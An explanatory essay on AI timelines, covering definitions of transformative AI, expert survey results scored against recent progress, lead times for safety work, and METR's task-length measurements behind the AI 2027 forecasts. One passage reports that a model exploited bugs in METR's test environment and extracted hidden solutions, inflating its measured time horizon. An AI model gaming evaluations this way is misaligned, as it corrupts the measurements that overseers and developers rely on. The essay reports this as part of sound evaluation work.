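# Whether AI will be transformative within ten years, and what that means for which safety work to start now

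## What "transformative" and "timeline" mean, and why lead times matter

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, forecasters and the companies that build AI disagree about whether it will arrive within ten years. The answer matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, because much safety work takes years to produce anything useful. A research lead at an AI lab who staffs a three-year project, a funder who pays for a new institute and a student who begins a doctorate are all assuming that transformative AI won't arrive before their work can help.

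### The milestones people date

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy and now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted a standard of importance, not a description of a machine. So he asked which developments in history had mattered most, settled on farming and industrialisation, and defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either of them. He conceded that this leaves a lot to judgment and added a more detailed test, which AI passes if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

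- systems that could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- systems that could perform, unaided and for roughly what human workers cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, if it becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

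Karnofsky thought that anything passing the detailed test would quite likely pass the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. For example, the detailed test's jobs criterion concerns what AI systems could do and at what price, so AI might meet it on the day of its release even if firms took years to put it to work.

The term is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from clear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Usage has also drifted. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some people apply the term to change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for the far larger scale Karnofsky had in mind. Open Philanthropy later reported that most newcomers misread its definition, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th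 industrial revolution". Two people who both expect AI to matter as much as electricity within ten years could therefore disagree about whether it will be transformative by then, if only one of them uses Karnofsky's definition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. The LessWrong forum's entry *Transformative AI* explains that AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects. Either could come without the other, at least for a while. A system that only sped up science enormously might be transformative but still fall well short of AGI. Definitions of AGI also vary so much that the philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but hard to locate from inside the mist. He notes that an article in *Nature*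 had already argued that current systems qualify, though he would set the bar higher. AI companies also use their own terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made predictions about "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before anyone could check Anthropic's prediction.

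The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts dates for narrower milestones, such as the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone in plain terms as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it more exactly through a thought experiment in which a present-day lab removes all its human coders and runs the AI system on 5% of its computing power. The system qualifies if coding then goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

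But coding is only part of AI research. Somebody still has to pick the direction, choose experiments and learn from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher's research taste and can also do all the coding, so a lab would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Forecasters care about this milestone because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, which speed it up further. Broader abilities follow the superhuman AI researcher quickly if that loop is strong but may take years if it is weak, in which case knowing when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive does little to help predict when anything else will.

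Forecasters can also set abilities aside and estimate when AI will have a large effect on economic growth, say the year in which world output begins to grow several times faster than it does now. This milestone is close to Karnofsky's rough definition, and it requires more than a capable system. Businesses have to buy the technology and reorganise around it, and regulators have to allow it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who might have more raw ability than anyone in the firm but still lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require.

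Two people can agree about everything that is going to happen and still give different dates for "AGI". Suppose an engineer at a lab gives the year in which her employer could do without its software engineers, and an economist gives the year in which economic growth accelerates sharply. Their dates could be a decade apart, and a journalist would mistake this for a dispute between an optimist and a sceptic.

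In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task came decades before the median date for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so part of that gap must come from how the questions were worded.

### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated milestone will be reached. People who give a single year are summarising that distribution, but they do it in different ways. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

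| Year from now | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 8% | 63% |
| Later, or never | 37% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is year 2. The median, the point by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in year 4. Someone with this timeline could truthfully say that year 2 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not arrive by the end of year 2, since the chance that it will is only 30%. The mode comes before the median because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive arbitrarily late, which gives the distribution a long tail of later years. Ord finds that nearly all the published distributions from well-known forecasters have this shape, including those from people with opposite reputations. He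 also suspects that most listeners treat a named year as a deadline, after which they can complain that the milestone hasn't arrived.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has the forecasters' most likely year in its title, but their medians were somewhat later, as a note they added that November explains. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's central output and announced a postponement. The group objected to some of these reports, including The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The forecasters had moved their dates later, but part of the reported delay was the difference between a mode and a median, which would have appeared even if none of them had changed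 their mind.

A forecast can also be conditional, meaning that it holds only under some assumption, usually that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives his dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", as quoted in a late-2026 post on timelines by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group's supporting documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but that members had thought little about the matter and some were assuming no slowdown. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible.

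This is reasonable to forecast, but a planner cannot use it unadjusted. If the invented table is a conditional forecast, and there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past year 5, then the chance of arrival within five years is three quarters of 63%, or about 47%. A planner who uses the 63% figure without this correction will plan for too early a date. The size of the correction depends on politics and company decisions, and people who model AI progress have no special knowledge of either.

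### Lead time

Lead time is the delay between deciding to start a project, or to hire someone, and the first useful result. Call it *L* years, and let *T* be the number of years until the milestone. Work meant to prepare for the milestone helps only if *T* is greater than *L*. Nobody knows *T*, so a planner needs the probability that *T* exceeds *L*, which is one minus the probability that the milestone arrives by year *L*. If the work is worth *V* when it comes in time and nothing when late, its expected value is *V* times the probability that *T* exceeds *L*.

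On the invented timeline, a five-year doctorate in AI safety begun today has a 37% chance of being finished before the milestone, or 53% after the allowance for a slowdown. A one-year project has a 90% chance on the unadjusted figures. To be the better choice, the doctorate would have to be worth about two and a half times as much as the one-year project if both are finished in time. That is a real handicap, but the doctorate could still be the better choice. Ord argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that a five-year project might lose as much as half of its expected value to the chance that AI arrives first, and still be the right choice if it would otherwise have ten times the impact. The hard part is judging whether a particular doctorate is worth ten times a particular short project, and the arithmetic doesn't help with that.

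The example is also too simple in other ways. Doctoral students publish before they graduate, so some of the value may come in the second or third year. Other kinds of work may not affect the world until well after they are finished, and the lead time runs until that first effect. Ord puts the lead time of a book at about five years, because the author must find a publisher, write the book, wait for it to come out and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone. His list of slow but potentially valuable work also includes founding a research field, building an organisation and rising through a government department.

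Planners also have to choose which milestone to use as the deadline. Ord chooses transformative AI because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted. Mowshowitz lists several other candidates, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. The right deadline probably depends on the project. A lab needs a method for supervising AI researchers by the time it hands its research over to them, which could be long before the economy changes noticeably. A scheme to support displaced workers needs to be ready by the time jobs begin to disappear.

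Companies sometimes tie such a deadline to a capability rather than a date. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), Anthropic has set its threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. If those measures take a year to build, the company has to start a year before it reaches the threshold, so it still needs a timeline.

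Safety work comes in several kinds, and their lead times differ widely. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Interpretability research looks inside a model to find out how it produces its outputs. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The *Progress Report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit specialising in evaluations, describes building tools to track dangerous capabilities and working out how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability. Security work protects models from theft and keeps them within the limits their developers set. Policy work covers laws, treaties and company commitments. It mostly addresses what Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) called strategic risks, which arise from how powerful actors respond to AI, rather than misalignment risks, which arise from the systems themselves.

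An evaluation can be quick once the tools and staff exist. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for a review in 2026. Treaties and alternatives to today's alignment methods take much longer, and adding people may not speed them up much. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union needed to prove to each other that they had given up bombers. Eventually somebody proposed sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord believes people reach ideas like that only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many of those who now call a verified AI agreement impossible have thought about it for less than a day.

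Some decision-makers can hedge against uncertain timelines more easily than others. A lab's research lead can move existing staff between projects fairly quickly, though new hires take longer to become useful. A funder can support both work that would help soon and work that would take longer. Its view of timelines also affects how much it spends on AI. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he would not have ranked the cause so highly without a real chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Mowshowitz wants plans that hold up whether transformative AI arrives early or late. He thinks equally poorly of plans that need more time than there may be and plans that bet on early arrival with no fallback. Someone choosing a career can rarely meet that standard, since half a doctorate is worth less than half as much as a finished one. Ord wants the safety community as a whole to cover every plausible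 arrival date, with individuals specialising in what they are well placed to do instead of each having to hedge.

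## Expert surveys and forecasting panels, scored against results

The main expert surveys and forecasting panels give median dates for transformative AI ranging from the early 2040s to the end of the century, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions. Many of the respondents also made forecasts about 2025 and 2026, which can now be compared with what happened.

### What the panels expect

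AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the project's fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the sample. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

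The survey's best-known question is about when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers give a 50% chance of this by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

A 10% response rate would be a serious problem if people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against this, including paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the topic vague in the invitation. The organisers think their sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the surveyed venues, and such people probably expect advanced AI sooner than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys like this attract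 researchers who are optimistic about their field. It's hard to say which bias is larger. A clearer defect is that the answers were 21 months old on publication.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is more current. It questions AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists every month, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

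- it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely most LEAP panelists are to agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year this would probably happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but chose 2047 as the likely year.

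Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the condition. Multiplying the 80% chance that the condition is met by the 25% conditional chance for 2039 gives an overall chance of 20% by that year, which suggests roughly 15% within ten years. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximations, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

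Another question in the same round comes closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. It uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI's impact will be at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be at level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture, well above the 20% for AGI by 2039. The two estimates could both be right, since transformative AI need not be AGI. But the 35% is a mean while the 20% comes from medians, and a minority of very high answers can raise a mean substantially.

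### How the question moves the answer

AI Impacts also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable. In the 2024 survey, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. In 2023, the dates were 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for every task, even though doing every task should include doing every job. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey* that the 2023 answers could not both make sense.

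AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to both questions to consider what is feasible, not what firms will adopt, so slow adoption by businesses isn't an obvious explanation for the gap between the two dates. Different respondents answered each question, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. The question about occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, including one that the respondent expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon or a judge may well make full automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" in general. In presenting the 2024 results, the organisers said they don't know why the gap is so large.

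The question's wording matters more for a ten-year decision than the gap between 2042 and 2098 suggests. In the 2023 data, researchers asked about machines doing every task gave a 20% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2036. Those asked about all occupations being automatable did not give even a 10% chance until 2037. The researchers were randomly assigned to the two wordings, and their ten-year probabilities differed by about a factor of three.

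The method of combining answers also has a large effect. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. If three people in ten give a milestone a 90% chance by 2036 and the other seven give it 5%, the mean is about 30% but the median is 5%. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, took medians, used more flexible curves and pooled the two wordings. It put the 20% date at 2048 and the 50% date at 2073. Adamczewski also found that the earlier of the two original results, 2047, had received far more coverage than the later one.

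LEAP's questions have also had wording problems. In 2025 it gave panelists three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s ...* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptical respondents with no suitable answer. The question also asked what share of panelists would eventually pick each scenario as the best match, which isn't the same as the probability of that scenario. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and later corrected its report. Neither the original nor the corrected figure is very useful as an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030.

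Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. The survey counted any system as AGI if it could perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. So about two thirds thought AGI had arrived or expected it within five years, although 52.4% of all respondents said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. This is the most recent of the surveys, but the sample is small.

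The table gives the dates with the chance of arrival by about 2036. Most entries in the last column are interpolations.

| Source and date of answers | Milestone | 50% date | Chance by about 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 | About 30% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | All occupations automatable | 2116 | Just under 10% |
| Portfolio on AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 | Probably above 30% |
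| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | About 15% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Impact at least as large as agriculture's | Not asked | 35% by 2040 |

### The forecasters' record

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd has a stake in this conclusion because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he is fairly hard on himself, and much of his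 evidence is his own forecasts as a LEAP panelist.

His clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

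The forecasts for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, are also evidence of underestimation, but weaker evidence than the FrontierMath result. Todd writes that most people expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. The institute's own figures show median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and only slightly below those of the experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months to go.

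Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd's figures show them at $100 billion by July. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that respondents to an earlier survey, about AI in 2025, predicted only about half of the AGI companies' actual combined revenue. Todd may have overcorrected, since his median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

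The largest miss was in mathematics. The median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, and Todd warns that validation could take several years. OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other long-standing problems. If even a modest share of these are correct, the median forecast was more than 25 years too late.

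LEAP's experts did better on an easier version of the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter at 81% or more and a quarter at 30% or less. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

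Other evaluations were more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the benchmark forecasts from the survey about 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. They were too low by 12 to 13 points on a test of simple computer use, and by 20 points on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

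Timing helps explain why this group did so well on FrontierMath. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024. People who answered after the announcement extrapolated well from the jump and gave much higher numbers.

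Metaculus, a public website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them later, has a mixed record. An analyst writing in a personal capacity for Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes for accuracy. Its forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in measures of research output and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. On AI questions in general, Metaculus did better than chance but worse than on other subjects.

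In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall. Progress had been faster than they expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed with them at the time and says the effects have not appeared. But this success is weak evidence about longer timelines, because someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, particularly if economic effects lag behind capabilities.

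### Whether the long-range dates are too late

Todd's scorecard covers about 18 months, while the panels' central dates for AGI are decades away. Still, there is good reason to think the short-range errors carry over to long-range forecasts. Todd attributes his errors to two habits. He placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend in AI capabilities and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He also underestimated early gains on benchmarks, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks negligible but can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A panelist with these habits would also tend to forecast too late a date for AGI.

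AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every new survey, first by two years, then twelve, then five. Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Three revisions are limited evidence, especially since the respondents changed between surveys, but they look more like people updating too slowly than like random error.

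The mathematics forecast was long-range and seems to have failed outright, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because of a selection problem. Among milestones that researchers dated to the 2050s, the only ones anyone can score in 2026 are those that came early. Any that will arrive in the 2080s still look like reasonable forecasts. A list of long-range forecasts that can already be scored will therefore contain only underestimates of progress, even if the researchers erred equally often in both directions. A 50% date of 2054 also leaves some chance of an earlier result. Scoring the researchers properly would require the probability they gave for 2026 and the outcomes for all the other milestones in the survey.

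The benchmark results also amount to fewer independent tests than they appear to. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open problems in mathematics all reward long chains of reasoning towards a checkable answer, and AI companies found a way to train models to do this. A forecaster who didn't anticipate that development would have been too low on all three. Revenue is a more independent test, since customers had to find the products worth paying for, and forecasters underestimated it too.

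AGI as LEAP defines it requires much more than this. A system has to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, including those where feedback is slow or where nobody agrees on what counts as good work, so the date depends on the slowest occupation. High-level machine intelligence is harder still because it also includes physical tasks, and the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about robotics. Rapid progress in mathematics could leave either date almost unchanged if the last few abilities are the hard ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, so these forecasts can't be calibrated directly.

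Some of the correction has already happened, because LEAP's experts had seen a year of surprising results when they gave 2050 as their date in the spring of 2026. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely matter about as much as electricity rose from 38% in the summer of 2025 to 53% in the spring of 2026. Moving their date earlier because of FrontierMath scores from 2025 would partly count the same evidence twice. This argument doesn't apply to anything that happened after 11 May, including the Navier–Stokes announcement, or to AI Impacts' answers from 2024.

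On balance, the panels' dates are probably too late, but it is much harder to say by how much. Todd's forecast allowed about five years for FrontierMath to reach 97%, and AI reached 94% in 13 months, four or five times as fast. If the time to AGI shrank by the same factor, LEAP's 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would become about five. But the survey that Epoch AI scored was almost exactly right on the same benchmark, and applying its record would leave LEAP's date at 2050. Both calculations are crude, and the scorecards don't show which is closer to the truth. A planner could reasonably raise LEAP's ten-year figure of about 15%, but would have to use judgement to decide by how much.

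Survey answers are hard to assess partly because they don't show the reasoning behind them. An explicit model lets readers calculate how much correcting an assumption would change the predicted date. Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system and then projected when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a later check, which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. For example, if a system needed a million times today's effective compute, developers would get there in ten years at fourfold growth a year and in six at tenfold growth. The estimate of a million could itself be badly wrong, but critics can see it and dispute it.

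## AI 2027: a forecast from task-length trends, and its revisions

The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from what AI systems can already do, measured by how long the same work takes a person, whereas Bio Anchors started from an estimate of the computing power required. The project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, made this approach famous. The group has since moved its forecast dates later once and earlier three times.

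### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks wear out. AI systems go from failing a test to acing it within a few years, and nobody can compare the old scores with those on the harder test that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got round this by placing every task on a single scale, the time a human expert needs to do it. The method has five steps:

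1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. Its original study had 170 tasks, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), ranging from spotting a suspicious file in a few seconds to eight-hour programming projects.
2. It runs each AI model on the tasks and records its successes and failures.
3. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
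4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon, and does the same at 80%.
5. It plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a trend.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Suppose the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so that multiplying the length by a given factor always divides the odds of success by the same amount. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes multiplies the length by about 11 and cuts the odds from 4:1 to 1:1. Another factor of 11, to about 52 hours, would cut them to 1:4, a 20% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon would therefore fail at many one-hour tasks and occasionally complete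 one that takes a person a week.

The figures below for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the rest come from other accounts of METR's results. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the table is a better guide to the trend than to exact ratios between models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
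| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 120-fold in about four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, doubling every seven months, and then 180-fold in under three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling in less than five months. In its original study, METR put the doubling time at seven months for the whole period since 2019, while Infobae, citing *Nature*, puts it at three months for 2024 alone.

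Anyone forecasting from the trend has to decide whether the faster pace will last. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, doubted in December 2025 that it would. AI companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and he thought they couldn't keep raising that spending so quickly once it made up most of their training budget. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April 2026 he had seen no sign of one, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

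The choice of trend moves the forecast by 21 months. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, it has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings, to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. Those doublings take 28 months at four months each and 49 months at seven months each. Counting from April 2026, AI would reach a one-year horizon in August 2028 on the fast trend and in May 2030 on the slow one.

### What the measure misses

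A 50% success rate is a low bar for replacing a worker, so the AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon, though many jobs demand far better than that. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours, which is a little over nine doublings short of a working year. If the 50% and 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon reaches a working year in roughly May 2029 on the fast trend and September 2031 on the slow one, about nine and 16 months later than the 50% horizon does.

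Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis reject the task-length scale. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls GPT-4's four-minute mark arbitrary, because how long a question takes to answer depends on its length, the reasoning it requires and what the person already knows. Marcus and Davis think one reasonable set of questions could put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes. They ask where songwriting would go on the scale, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years.

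Their objection matters more for predicting dates from the graph than for estimating the doubling time. If a different set of tasks multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the doubling time wouldn't change, but the trend would reach a given length at a different date. The gap between 30 seconds and 20 minutes is a factor of 40, or more than five doublings, which would shift that date by 21 months on the fast trend and 37 on the slow one. Progress might also look slower on other kinds of task, in which case the doubling time would change too.

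Almost all of METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they rarely require dealing with other people. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly similar trends for its cleaner and messier tasks, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show whether the trend holds for tasks messier than those it tested.

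In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to argue that the tasks it completes in real work are much shorter than METR's trend implies. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This growth data covers only four months at one company, but it is a more serious challenge than a general complaint about benchmarks because the forecasts depend on the growth rate.

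Horizons have also become harder to measure as models have improved. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it is running out of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

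GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was also hard to estimate because the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored these attempts. METR considers neither figure reliable, but judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not fully automate AI research.

METR has since tried a measure closer to research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model achieved a real gain of about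 1.5%. The test was demanding because the models started from a contest entry that was already highly optimised, but the results suggest that long coding horizons don't translate directly into good research.

### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, originally extrapolated to the horizon at which an AI system could replace a lab's whole coding staff. Kokotajlo set this at an 80% horizon of three working years. He acknowledged that the choice was uncertain, and wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

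The model then adjusts METR's trend. Growth in chips, investment and staff will probably slow, which pushes the forecast date later. AI is beginning to speed up AI research, which brings the date forward. The horizon may also grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The AI Futures Project argues for this because it expects AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

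Even a small, steady shortening of the doubling time makes a large difference. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and an unlimited number fit into 40 months. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, his superexponential curve forecast an automated coder in 2029, and a pure exponential forecast one in 2034. An exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

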